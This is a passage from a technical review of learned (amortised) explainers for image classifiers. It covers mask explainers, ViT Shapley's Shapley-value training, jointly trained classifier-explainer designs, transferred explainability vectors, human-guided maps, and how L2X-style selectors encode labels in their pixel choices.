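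Phang and colleagues conclude that explainers for a fixed classifier and explainers for many classifiers serve different purposes. Their own explainer takes the classifier's internal features as input, which ties it more closely to the classifier. When they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, the masks changed more and more. Scrambling the weights also scrambles the explainer's input, so this result is weaker evidence of that tie than it may seem. Dabkowski and Gal's explainer doesn't use the classifier after training, so the same test would leave its masks unchanged unless someone retrained the explainer.

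Access to the features also meant that the explainer needed much less training data. With a pool of changing classifiers, Phang and colleagues trained on ten images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and got a localisation error of 38.5%, against 35.8% for full training. The number of classes mattered more than the number of images, since training on 125 images from each of 100 classes gave a worse result despite the larger total.

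### One mask for every class

Stalder and colleagues' explainer gives each label its own mask, since a photograph may contain several labelled objects, such as a person in a car with a dog. They used DeepLabV3, a network designed to outline objects, but trained it from scratch so that it wouldn't start with knowledge of outlines learned from human-labelled data. They adapted the classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, to two collections of photographs with several labels per image, VOC-2007 and COCO-2014, and then froze them.

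During training, the method merges the masks of all labels present in the image by taking the highest value at each pixel. The classifier should predict the correct set of labels when the merged mask is applied to the image, and its output should be as uncertain as possible across all classes when the inverse mask is applied. Żołna and colleagues had also aimed for uncertain output, because a mask that only has to lower the probability of one dog breed may push the classifier towards another breed without hiding the dog.

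The remaining terms control the size and smoothness of the masks. Masks for absent labels should be small, and a mask for a present label incurs an extra penalty if its area falls below a minimum or exceeds a maximum.

To test whether the masks were specific to their classes, Stalder and colleagues masked images of one class with the mask for another. For VOC-2007 images containing dogs, VGG-16 gave these average probabilities, in per cent, for "dog":

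| Source of the masks | No mask | Dog mask | Cat mask | Person mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues' explainer | 58.0 | 57.6 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 58.0 | 41.9 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| RISE, which averages many random masks by score | 58.0 | 45.1 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss, in the new network | 58.0 | 61.2 | 57.6 | 58.8 |

The explainer's dog mask preserves almost all the evidence for "dog", and its other masks remove that evidence. With Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the masks barely distinguish between classes. Stalder and colleagues had to put that loss into their own network because Dabkowski and Gal's architecture did not fit classifiers with several labels per image. The result is therefore not a test of Dabkowski and Gal's complete system.

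Agreement with human outlines was less consistent. On VOC-2007 with VGG-16, the explainer's masks agreed with the outlines on 74.6% of pixels, compared with 70.5% for Grad-CAM and 66.3% for an empty mask. On COCO-2014 with ResNet-50, they agreed on 65.3%, less than both Grad-CAM (67.3%) and an empty mask (70.4%). Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs of explainer and classifier are hard to train, and that an explanation need not cover the whole object, since a classifier may use only part of it, such as a face.

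The explainer took 8 seconds to explain 210 images, about as long as Grad-CAM. Extremal Perturbations, which searches for a mask for each image separately, took nearly six hours. Training the explainer took up to 12 hours on VOC-2007 and up to two days on COCO-2014.

Some of the masks do seem to reflect the classifier's behavior. In a picture without a bottle, VGG-16 gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%, and the explainer produced a substantial bottle mask. Masks for trains included the tracks, which appear in most training pictures of trains. Other methods also marked the tracks, which makes it more likely that the classifier uses them.

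A remaining weakness is that Stalder and colleagues used the correct labels, not the classifier's predictions, to choose which masks to merge. They argue that this helps explain objects the classifier misses, and they assume that the classifier makes few mistakes on the training images. In the rare cases where the largest mask belonged to a class other than the classifier's top choice, they suggest that the explainer may have learned to detect the object better than the classifier. If so, the explainer detects objects well but explains the classifier poorly. Training on the classifier's own predictions would tie the explainer more directly to the classifier, but it would require choosing a probability above which a label counts as predicted.

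The method also fills hidden regions with black. Stalder and colleagues note that the classifier gives relatively high scores to all classes on a completely black image. Mask training can therefore produce a wrong explanation of an image even when the optimisation succeeds, because the classifier never learned to handle missing pixels.

### Shapley values and the problem of missing patches

A mask mostly sorts pixels into kept and hidden. It doesn't divide the credit among them, and many tasks need exactly that. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do it by averaging a region's effect over every set of other regions to which one could add it. If v(S) is the classifier's score when only the regions in S are visible, and there are d regions, the value of region i is:

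φᵢ = average over sizes k = 0, …, d − 1 of the average of v(S with i) − v(S), over all sets S of k other regions

Suppose an image has two patches. The score for "grebe" is 0.1 with neither visible, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both. Adding the first patch to an empty image raises the score by 0.4, and adding it after the second raises it by 0.6, so its value is the average, 0.5. For the second patch, the increases are 0.2 and 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The values always add up to the total change in the score, and a region that never changes the score gets zero.

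A vision transformer usually divides an image into 196 patches, which gives 2¹⁹⁶ possible sets of patches, far too many to run through the classifier. The classifier also needs a sensible way to handle an image with patches missing. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) deals with both problems in a system called ViT Shapley.

Attention masking can hide a patch from a transformer without filling it with a replacement colour. In each layer, the attention mechanism computes a number for every pair of patches and converts these numbers into weights that sum to one. Masking sets the numbers for hidden patches to a very large negative value before this conversion, so their weights become zero. If every layer does this, no information from a hidden patch can reach the prediction.

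This avoids adding evidence, but an image with most of its patches missing is still unlike anything in ordinary training. Covert and colleagues found that predictions stayed close to the originals with less than a quarter of the patches missing, and then began to drift. They therefore trained a surrogate, a copy of the classifier that learns to cope with missing patches. For each training image, they chose how many patches to show, with every number equally likely, and picked those patches at random. The surrogate then learned to match the original classifier's prediction on the full image:

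surrogate loss = average difference between f(full image) and g(visible patches)

Here f is the original classifier, g is the surrogate, and the difference is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With this training, hiding patches by attention masking worked about as well as filling them with zeros, so the training matters more than the hiding method. Anyone who controls the classifier's original training can include random masking in it and skip the surrogate.

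A perfect surrogate returns the average of the classifier's predictions over all images that agree with the visible patches. Suppose the classifier uses only the bird's red eye, but red-eyed birds in the data nearly always sit on open water. Given only the water patches, the surrogate should predict a fairly high score for "grebe", because the hidden patches probably contain a red eye. The water then gets credit although the classifier never used it. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) describe this kind of averaging as explaining which information the prediction depends on, rather than which inputs enter the calculation. The Shapley values may therefore mislead someone looking for shortcuts, by pointing to one that exists in the data but not in the classifier.

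### Learning Shapley values without knowing them

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP most relevant here, estimates Shapley values by fitting an additive formula to the scores of many partly hidden images. It starts again for each image. Jethani and colleagues turned the same calculation into a training loss for an explainer, and Covert and colleagues adapted it to transformers. For a random set S of visible patches, the loss is:

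(v(S) − v(nothing) − sum of the predicted values in S)²

The predicted values must sum to v(everything) − v(nothing). Training draws very small and very large sets of patches most often. For an image with d patches, it chooses a set size k with probability proportional to 1/(k × (d − k)), then picks k patches at random.

The two-patch example shows why the constraint is necessary. Without it, the best predictions would be 0.4 and 0.2, because these match the rise from showing each patch alone. But they sum to 0.6 instead of 0.8. The explainer corrects this by dividing the missing 0.2 equally between the patches, which gives the true Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.3. With more patches, the correction alone doesn't produce the true values, but Jethani and colleagues prove that it always brings the estimate closer to them unless the sum was already right.

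Nobody has to compute a true Shapley value for this training. Covert and colleagues prove that reducing the loss also controls the error:

average error ≤ √(2 × H × (L − L*))

The error is the distance between the predicted and true values across all patches of an image. L is the explainer's average loss, L* is the loss the true values would give, and H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(d − 1). L* is usually above zero because a sum of separate contributions can't reproduce interactions between patches.

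In the example, H is 1. The true values miss the score by 0.1 on each patch alone, so L* is 0.01. An explainer that predicts 0.4 for both patches has a loss of 0.02. The theorem then limits its error to √0.02, or about 0.14. Its actual error, the distance between (0.4, 0.4) and the true values (0.5, 0.3), is also √0.02.

For 196 patches, H is about 5.85, so guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.1 would require a loss within 0.00085 of L*. Since L* is unknown in practice, the theorem can't be used to certify a particular explainer. Covert and colleagues also consider the bound too loose to measure an explainer's quality. The bound does justify choosing between explainers by their loss on held-out images. It applies to the Shapley values of v, which here comes from the surrogate, so it doesn't cover errors in the surrogate itself.

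### What ViT Shapley gains and what it costs

Covert and colleagues tested ViT Shapley on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, and on MURA, a collection of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. They used the deletion score, which is the average probability of the class as patches are removed from most to least important, so lower is better. On ImageNette, ViT Shapley scored 0.691, compared with 0.779 for the best competing method and 0.951 for a random order. On MURA it scored 0.307, compared with 0.537 for the best competing method. This test favoured ViT Shapley because it used the same surrogate that defined the method's training target. But ViT Shapley also did best when a separately trained network was used to measure the accuracy lost as important patches were removed.

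The explainer was particularly strong on labels other than the correct one. Covert and colleagues measured how well the summed values of hidden patches correlated with the actual fall in the score. For the incorrect ImageNette labels, the correlation was 0.67. The best rival method reached 0.29, and several, including Grad-CAM, had strongly negative correlations. Accurate values for incorrect labels help a user find out, for example, which parts of a photograph of a grebe supported the label "albatross".

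A Shapley value has a right answer that one can at least approximate by brute force, unlike a mask for the smallest region. Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence on 100 images. The explainer's values correlated with KernelSHAP's at nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the others. KernelSHAP's values scored noticeably better on deletion, at 0.589. The explainer therefore makes real errors, although it beats the other fast methods.

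One pass of the explainer takes about 10 milliseconds. Ordinary KernelSHAP needed roughly 120,000 runs of the classifier to match the explainer's accuracy, and a version that pairs each set of patches with its complement needed about 40,000. Running the paired version until it converged took between 30 minutes and two hours per image.

Training the explainer took 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 for MURA on two graphics cards, not counting the surrogate. At the speed Covert and colleagues report, KernelSHAP's 40,000 runs per image take about four minutes, so the 19 hours of training save time only beyond roughly 285 images. For fewer images, KernelSHAP is the better choice, and it can run longer for better values. RISE took about 8 seconds per image, so training saves time over RISE only beyond about 8,300 images, but RISE's deletion score was only 0.860.

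The saving depends heavily on the number of regions. Jethani and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed only 1,200 to 2,000 runs to match their explainer on tables with 12 to 96 columns.

### Explainers from 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies the Shapley loss in new settings. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses it for models that answer questions about images, where an accurate KernelSHAP estimate can need thousands of runs of a very large model. *CASPER* (2026) adds an explainer trained with this loss to a classifier that detects gravitational waves. The loss formula printed in *CASPER* squares only the change in the classifier's output, but training won't produce Shapley values unless the square covers the whole difference between that change and the sum of the predicted values.

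A simpler option is to compute reference Shapley values for a training set with a slow method, then train the explainer to reproduce them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for text. It computes the reference values by sampling and trains a language model to predict a score for each word. Training the explainer is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't require running the classifier. But the explainer also learns any errors in the reference values, and computing these values for images is slow. At four minutes per image, ImageNette's 9,469 training images would take about 26 days. Noisier values that take less time to compute might be good enough.

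*Learn to Rank* objects to training an explainer to imitate another method, because the explainer can pick up that method's biases. It also objects to losses that assume a small, separable part of the image carries all the evidence. It instead trains its explainer directly on the deletion score and its opposite, the insertion score, which measures how quickly the probability rises as important pixels are added.

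Both scores depend only on how the pixels are ranked by importance, which makes them hard to train on. A tiny change in importance usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but the score can jump when two pixels swap places. The method replaces the strict ranking with a soft one, in which a region can belong partly to the top ten, for example, and partly to the rest. If two regions have almost equal importance, both get partial membership, and the loss changes smoothly as one overtakes the other. To save computation, the method ranks grid cells instead of single pixels during training, and it varies the grid so that the explainer doesn't adapt to one division of the image.

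The explainer produces a pixel-level map for a vision transformer in one pass, much finer than the 14×14 patches of ViT Shapley. A user can also refine the map for a single image with a few gradient steps through the classifier. *Learn to Rank* reports consistent improvements over other methods on quantitative measures. However, good deletion and insertion scores are weak evidence because the explainer trained on them, so a builder who adopts this training target needs another test to judge the maps.

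Some explainers, including *EXP-CAM* (2025) and the one by Suhail and colleagues, require the masked image to reproduce the classifier's activations in several layers as well as its output. A classifier can give two images the same label for different reasons, and matching the intermediate layers makes this less likely. In one example, a mask for a photograph of an Entlebucher mountain dog kept only about 5% of the pixels, mostly on the dog. Whether such a small region reproduces the original computation has to be judged by how closely the activations match, because a mask can look neat without reproducing it.

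### Which target to choose

A mask is the better target when a person needs to see which parts of an image were enough for the classifier's decision, and it is easy to check by running the classifier on the masked image. Separate masks for each class make sense for photographs with several labels, provided the classifier is accurate on its training data. If a developer suspects that the classifier reaches the right label in an unexpected way, training the explainer to match the classifier's internal activations is worth the extra terms in the loss.

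Shapley values are preferable when the size of each contribution matters, or when some regions count against the label. They also divide credit more evenly between regions that provide the same evidence. Suppose either the grebe's eye or its beak is enough to raise the score from 0 to 0.9, and showing both adds nothing. A smallest sufficient region contains only one of them, chosen more or less arbitrarily, while the Shapley values are 0.45 for each. But a reader could easily conclude from these values that the classifier needs both, so they can't replace the mask for showing what would have been enough.

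Training on the ranking suits someone who needs sharp maps and only cares which pixels matter most. The ranking doesn't show how much more one region matters than another.

Whatever its training target, an explainer is specific to the version of the classifier it was trained with. If it receives only the image and the label, it will keep producing the same masks after someone updates the classifier, and readers won't be able to tell from the masks that they are out of date.

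## Training the classifier and the explainer together

An explainer for a finished classifier has to describe whatever that classifier does, even if no small mask or simple sum describes it well. Joint training can make explanations more faithful by changing the classifier into one that is easier to explain. *Training Deep Models to be Explained with Fewer Examples* (2021) uses an explainer that accounts for predictions with a small number of training examples. When the classifier was trained first and then held fixed, its accuracy was high, but a few examples approximated its behaviour poorly. The paper therefore trains the classifier and explainer together and adds a penalty that favours short explanations.

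Training the classifier and the explainer together has two other advantages. A single pass can return both the label and the explanation, and the classifier can be made to work from what the explainer shows, so a region that never reaches the classifier can't have directly influenced the decision. The second advantage requires the classifier to compute its label from the explanation. In many designs, the map is instead an extra output, trained to imitate maps that someone has to supply.

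### A map that multiplies the features

Rio-Torto, Fernandes and Teixeira (2020), in *Understanding the decisions of CNNs*, call their way of building the explanation into the classifier an in-model approach. They had tried out such a design on a small scale in 2019. Its explainer is a convolutional network that shrinks the image, enlarges it again and outputs a map of the same size as the image. The classifier has four stages, each with two convolutional layers and a pooling layer, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Before every pooling layer, the classifier multiplies its features by the map:

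stage output = pool(features × map)

Where the map is 1, the features pass through unchanged, and where it is 0, they disappear.

Training has three phases. The classifier first trains alone with an all-white map, which hides nothing. Next, the explainer trains while the classifier is frozen. Finally, both train together. Nobody supplies correct maps, so the explainer learns only from the classification loss and an L1 penalty that keeps the map small. The penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the map's absolute values.

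The main experiment used 1,000 computer-drawn images of circles, 618 of which also contained a triangle. The classifier had to say whether a triangle was present. When the triangle had a colour of its own, the map settled on it without any penalty. When colour gave no clue, the unpenalised map covered the whole image, and the result depended on λ:

| λ | What the map showed |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | The triangle and the circles |
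| 10⁻⁶ | The triangle |
| 10⁻⁴ | Almost nothing |

The best setting here is clearly 10⁻⁶ because the correct explanation is known, which is usually not the case with photographs. If a classifier recognises grebes by the water, someone who adjusts λ until the map shows the bird is choosing a map because it looks plausible, and may discard the faithful one.

The classifier may still use regions where the map is faint. If the map's value is 0.1, the next layer can multiply the features there by ten and recover them. One version of each published map blanks everything below 0.75, but the classifier still receives the features in the blanked regions.

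### What 100% against 62% means

The classifier trained alone reached about 62% accuracy on the triangle task. Since 61.8% of the images contain a triangle, always answering "triangle" would score about the same, so the classifier had learned almost nothing. With the explainer, the system reached 100%. Rio-Torto and colleagues attribute the improvement to the map, which forces the classifier to focus on the relevant parts of the image.

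This also undermines the comparison of explanations. When several post-hoc methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, were applied to the plain classifier, most of their maps highlighted irrelevant places such as the corners of the image, while the in-model map highlighted the triangle. But if a classifier gives nearly the same answer whatever the image contains, a post-hoc method has little to explain, and a map highlighting the triangle would have been wrong. A fair comparison would apply these methods to a plain classifier that can do the task.

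Finding a triangle among circles should be easy for a convolutional network, so the plain classifier's failure looks like a training problem. The full system had an additional network and three training phases of 50 epochs each (an epoch is normally one pass through the training data), and either could have solved the problem without help from the map's focus. If the first phase also left the full system's classifier at 62%, the explainer had nothing useful to learn from it in the second phase, and most of the improvement must have come in the third.

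The explainer may also have learned to recognise triangles itself. It could draw a bright patch where it finds one and leave the map dark otherwise, so that the classifier only has to detect whether the map is bright. This would be encoding, where the choice of what to show reveals the label, and the map would look perfect. One way to check is to give the classifier an image without a triangle together with the map from an image that has one. If it outputs "triangle", it is using the map to classify the image.

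The design was also tried on 16 classes of everyday objects, with 80 images each. The maps highlighted the neck and label of a bottle, the bumper of a car and the legs of a chair. A classifier could plausibly rely on these parts, but the maps were judged only by eye.

### One network that also scores its patches

Yoshikawa and colleagues do give their model maps to imitate. The final layer of their vision transformer produces both the class scores and each patch's contribution. They start from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures to match images with text. CLIP's text network turns phrases such as "a photo of a cat" into one list of numbers per class, and these lists form the final layer. Training keeps that layer fixed and adjusts all the earlier ones.

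The reference maps come from KernelSHAP, with 500 altered copies of each image. The explanation loss compares the two maps patch by patch:

explanation loss = average of (standardised patch score − standardised reference value)²

Standardising a map means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This preserves the pattern but discards the scale, so the patch scores, unlike Shapley values, don't have to add up to the change in the class score. They show which patches matter more than others, but can't be read as shares of the prediction.

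Since one layer produces both outputs, it is tempting to assume that the map must be faithful. But the class scores are computed from the whole-image features and never pass through the patch scores. Classifiers trained without the explanation loss show how little the shared layer guarantees. Their patch scores, read out by that same layer, had an average rank correlation of −0.145 with the KernelSHAP values. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated.)

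### Adding explanations to another classifier

Reference maps are expensive, so Yoshikawa and colleagues computed them for ImageNet and tried to transfer the resulting ability to other classifiers. They trained one network on ImageNet with both losses (α = 0.8) and another with the classification loss alone. The difference between their weights is the explainability vector:

explainability vector = weights trained with both losses − weights trained to classify only

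new weights = weights of another classifier + 0.7 × explainability vector

If a weight is 0.5 in the first network and 0.3 in the second, the vector's entry is 0.2. A weight of 0.1 in the other classifier then becomes 0.24. This takes under a second and needs no training, but all the networks must start from the same CLIP weights and keep the fixed text-based layer, which rules out many ordinary classifiers.

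The vector was tested on ten datasets, including car models, textures, satellite images, traffic signs and digits. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 89.0% to 88.6%, and the rank correlation with KernelSHAP rose from −0.145 to 0.200. The highest-scoring patch matched KernelSHAP's in 13.3% of images, up from 0.9%, while picking one of the 49 patches at random would match in 2%. Networks trained directly on reference maps for each dataset did better, with 90.9% accuracy, a rank correlation of 0.242 and a match in 24.8% of images.

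These agreement figures are low partly because the KernelSHAP maps used as the reference are noisy. Yoshikawa and colleagues ran KernelSHAP a second time on the same classifiers and compared its ten most important patches with those from the first run. The overlap was 0.211, where 1 is complete overlap, while the transferred maps' overlap with the first run was 0.279. Training on many noisy maps may average out some of the noise.

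To find out what the vector contributes, they replaced it with others. These results are averages over ten datasets, one of which differs from the set above:

| Vector added | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Top patch matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | −0.147 | 0.9% |
| Explainability vector | 91.1% | 0.204 | 13.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 90.9% | −0.144 | 1.0% |
| Explainability vector, first six layers only | 91.2% | −0.147 | 0.9% |
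| Explainability vector, last six layers only | 91.3% | 0.148 | 10.9% |
| Vector trained on shuffled maps | 90.9% | 0.190 | 7.9% |

The random vector does nothing, so the improvement isn't a side effect of disturbing the weights. Most of the effect comes from the last six layers.

The final row shows a control in which Yoshikawa and colleagues shuffled the reference maps, so that each training image came with the map of some other image, and retrained the source network. The resulting vector still produced 96% of the improvement in rank correlation. Most of the agreement with KernelSHAP therefore doesn't depend on having learned what matters in a particular image. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so the network probably learned, at least in part, where important patches usually are. The shuffled maps produced only 57% of the improvement in finding the single most important patch.

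### Do the transferred maps match the classifier?

A map can resemble KernelSHAP's without being faithful to the classifier, so Yoshikawa and colleagues also hid patches and measured how the modified classifier's predictions changed. Across ten datasets and four measures, the modified classifier's maps did at least as well as KernelSHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons and beat random maps in all 40. For traffic signs, hiding the patches the map ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.89 on average, compared with 0.29 for random patches. Hiding the lowest-ranked patches lowered it by less than 0.01.

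This is good evidence that the highlighted patches matter. But a map that always highlighted the centre would also beat a random one when the object is in the middle. A comparison with the maps from the shuffled vector would settle this, but the hiding test didn't include them.

Another experiment rules out a fixed pattern as the whole explanation. Yoshikawa and colleagues placed a handwritten digit and an item of clothing at random positions in each image. They trained one classifier to name the digit and another to name the clothing, then added the same explainability vector to both. In the clothing classifier's maps, 91.6% of the top patches fell on the clothing, which covered only 22.2% of all patches. In the digit classifier's maps, 56.8% fell on the digit, which covered 15.2%. Without the vector, only 4.6% of the top patches fell on the clothing and 1.0% on the digit. The maps of the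 same image thus differed with the classifier's task, as they should if the explainer is faithful. An explainer that only located objects would have produced the same map for both classifiers.

The digit classifier's map also had 42.5% of its top patches on the clothing, almost twice the clothing's share of the image. The clothing's position and type are unrelated to the digit, and the classifier was 99% accurate, so many of those patches are probably mistakes in the map. A user who saw only this map might conclude that the classifier had learned a shortcut.

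Adding the vector also changes the classifier. Its accuracy on car models fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend an external explainer if the classifier must stay as it is, for example because it has been certified.

A separate amortised explainer, trained on the same ImageNet maps with α set to 0, beat random maps in 38 of 40 comparisons when it explained the unmodified classifiers. It needs a second forward pass and about 88 million more parameters. Producing the label and explanation together takes 0.8 milliseconds per image, compared with about 0.4 for the single network and 257 for KernelSHAP. For most uses, saving 0.4 milliseconds is a weak reason to alter a classifier that already works.

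Computing the ImageNet maps and training the two source networks takes about 100 hours on one graphics card. Compared with running KernelSHAP for every image, the method saves time overall only after about 1.4 million explanations. Anyone who receives a finished vector from someone else can skip this setup.

### Training on human marks and sentences

The supervisor can also be a person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MEGL*, train a classifier on images for which annotators explained the label in writing and, in some cases, marked the regions that justify it. The loss has three parts:

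total loss = classification loss + λ₁ × text loss + λ₂ × map loss

The map is the classifier's Grad-CAM map, and the map loss measures how far it is from the marked region. The text loss compares an explanation written by a language model with the annotator's. The language model receives the classifier's features and an encoding of the photograph multiplied by the Grad-CAM map. Training on the text loss can therefore correct the map, and through it the classifier. For instance, if the annotator mentions skis, a map that hides the skis makes it harder for the language model to match the annotator's explanation.

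The first dataset, Object-ME, has 4,790 images in 40 classes, including 402 images with marked regions. The second, Action-ME, has 11,511 images in 127 classes, including 1,185 marked images. For images without marks, the map loss pulls the Grad-CAM map towards the average of all the marked regions. More than nine in ten images therefore get the same target map. If a bird is at the edge of its photograph, this target may pull the map away from the bird. As with the shuffled maps, the classifier learns from the average map where explanations usually are.

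The classifier was a vision transformer. Overlap between the Grad-CAM map and the human marks is the area they share divided by their combined area.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, *MEGL* | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, *MEGL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-ME | 78.6% | 83.2% | 0.332 | 0.352 |
| Action-ME | 88.5% | 89.8% | 0.335 | 0.368 |

The accuracy gain on Object-ME is substantial, and the sentences alone account for most of it. Training with the text loss but no map loss reached 82.2%. Adding the marked regions raised this to 82.3%, and the average map brought it to 83.2%. The sentences may be a richer form of label, which would improve the classifier's features whether or not its maps improved.

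The maps overlapped slightly more with the human marks, but that doesn't show they became more faithful to the classifier, because the annotators didn't know how it works. Zhang and colleagues report a measure of faithfulness for the sentences, but it scores how well a sentence matches the image, not how well it matches the classifier.

### When the map changes more than the classifier

Training on a target map could produce a more plausible map in two ways. The classifier could start using the marked region, or it could keep classifying images as before and change only the quantity from which the map is computed. Dembinsky and colleagues could tell which had happened in their clothing experiments because they knew where the shortcuts were.

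They penalised the input gradient during training, then mapped the finished classifiers with six methods. The maps moved onto the clothing most reliably for the three gradient-based methods. The improvement was weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers patches of the image. If the classifiers had stopped using the background, all six methods should have shown it to some extent. The *MEGL* overlap scores are open to the same doubt, since Grad-CAM produced the maps for both training and testing. Repeating the measurement with a method that hides parts of the image would be a simple check.

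Training that only partly changes the classifier can also make its maps less faithful. In one set of images, a coloured square in the corner matched the clothing label 95% of the time. Dembinsky and colleagues combined penalties on the map with training on altered images, some showing only the clothing. The classifier became more accurate on images where the square was uninformative, relied more on the clothing, and produced maps that concentrated on it. But the maps scored lower on fidelity, probably because the classifier still responded somewhat to the square while the maps had largely stopped showing it. The original maps looked less plausible, but they correctly highlighted the square and so were more useful for someone checking for shortcuts.

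Higher accuracy can't show that a classifier learned from the content of its target maps either. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces human marks with masks from a generator that trains alongside the classifier. The classifier first trains alone as a warm-up, then the two take turns. The generator learns to find a region that gives the correct label a high probability when shown alone, while the rest of the image gives it a low one. The classifier then learns to classify images while making its Grad-CAM map resemble that mask.

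On the VOC2007 photographs, this raised accuracy from 85.61% without a target map to 86.91%. Hong and colleagues also tried using the brightness of each pixel as the target, which has no particular connection to the label, and accuracy was 86.90%. On the other three collections in the VLCS benchmark, which includes VOC2007, the brightness target lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.6 points compared with no target, so it isn't generally helpful. But the gain on VOC2007 can't be attributed to the learned masks, because the brightness target produced almost the same gain.

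Anyone who trains a classifier on target maps can run this kind of control by repeating the training with shuffled maps. If accuracy rises by the same amount, the content of the maps didn't cause the gain. If agreement with the supervisor also stays the same, the maps may show little more than where objects usually are.

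## Explanations that carry the answer in the choice of pixels

Rio-Torto and colleagues' explainer may have found the triangle itself and passed the answer to the classifier as a bright patch. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated an extreme form of this fault with handwritten digits. An explainer chose a single pixel from each image, and a classifier that saw only that pixel named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit, so the information had to come from which pixel the explainer chose, which is called encoding.

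### How the explainer takes over the classification

That system was L2X, which belongs to the same family as another well-known system, INVASE. Both train two networks together. The selector, which is the explainer, sees the whole image and chooses some pixels. The predictor, which is the classifier, receives the image with all other pixels blanked and outputs a probability for each label. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average over all images of:

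log(probability of the correct label, given the shown pixels) − λ × number of pixels shown

INVASE uses this penalty, so the number of pixels can vary between images. L2X drops the penalty and fixes the number in advance.

The objective rewards small selections that allow accurate predictions, but it doesn't require the predictor to use the pixels' values. The predictor can also use which pixels are blank. Suppose the selector learns to recognise birds, and shows a single pixel of sky from each image, the top-left one for every grebe and the top-right one for every albatross. The predictor, which trains on these selections, learns which position goes with which bird, and then classifies every image correctly without being shown any part of the bird.

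Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective favours such codes. If the image fully determines the label, and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution shows at most one pixel per image. A digit image has 784 pixels, so there are 785 ways to show one pixel or none, and ten of these are enough to encode the ten digits. Showing exactly two pixels adds 306,936 more combinations, enough for the selector to encode both the label and how confident the prediction should be.

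They also prove that the objective leaves out any input whose only role is to decide which other inputs matter. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. Heart imaging is the relevant evidence when the patient's level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray is more useful when the level is normal. If the selector shows the X-ray only when troponin is normal, the predictor can infer the troponin level from receiving an X-ray. Showing troponin would add to the penalty without improving the prediction, so the explanation omits it, even though it mattered for every patient.

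To test this, they generated data with eleven inputs. The sign of the eleventh determined which of the others set the label, so a correct explanation always includes the eleventh input. Across three versions of the task, L2X included it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

### Checking the pixels with a separate network

Accuracy can't show whether the predictor has learned to read the answer from the choice of pixels. Jethani and colleagues therefore score selections with another network, EVAL-X, which never trains on the selector's choices. It trains on images in which each pixel is hidden or shown at random, with equal probability. The pattern of hidden pixels is unrelated to the label, so the network can learn only from the values of the visible pixels.

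The digit experiment used each method at the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% reached by a network trained on whole images.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With the pixels L2X selects, EVAL-X identifies the ten digits barely better than chance. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains both networks jointly, so the gap between REAL-X and BASE-X comes from the change in training. BASE-X signalled some 1s and 7s by showing very few pixels or none.

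EVAL-X is weak at scoring very small selections. A coin flip for each of 784 pixels leaves about 392 visible, so the network is practically never trained on an image with only a handful. A low score for such an image may partly reflect its unfamiliarity. The surrogate in ViT Shapley avoids this problem because every number of visible patches is equally likely during its training, and EVAL-X could be trained the same way. On the eleven-input data, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separate models, one for every possible set of inputs. EVAL-X's scores were lower by at most 0.027 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

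REAL-X applies the same idea during training. Each step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and hide each pixel by a coin flip.
2. Train the predictor to name the label from what remains.
3. Let the selector choose pixels from the same images, and run the predictor on those.
4. Adjust only the selector, to raise the probability of the correct label while showing few pixels.

The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn to associate them with classes. If the selector picks a pixel of sky to signal "grebe", the predictor treats it like any other pixel of sky, and the choice doesn't help it predict the class. Training the predictor fully before starting on the selector worked about as well. On the eleven-input data, REAL-X always selected the switch, but up to 11% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3% for INVASE.

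Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. Doctors diagnose this by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest, so a useful selection should include the edges of both. The predictors trained by L2X, INVASE and BASE-X were all at least 73% accurate, but EVAL-X reached only 52% to 54% on the same selections, close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had a mean rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

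The preference is clear, but it concerns plausibility, not faithfulness. Ranks are also relative, so a selection could rank first and still not be sufficient for a diagnosis.

### A definition and a three-bit example

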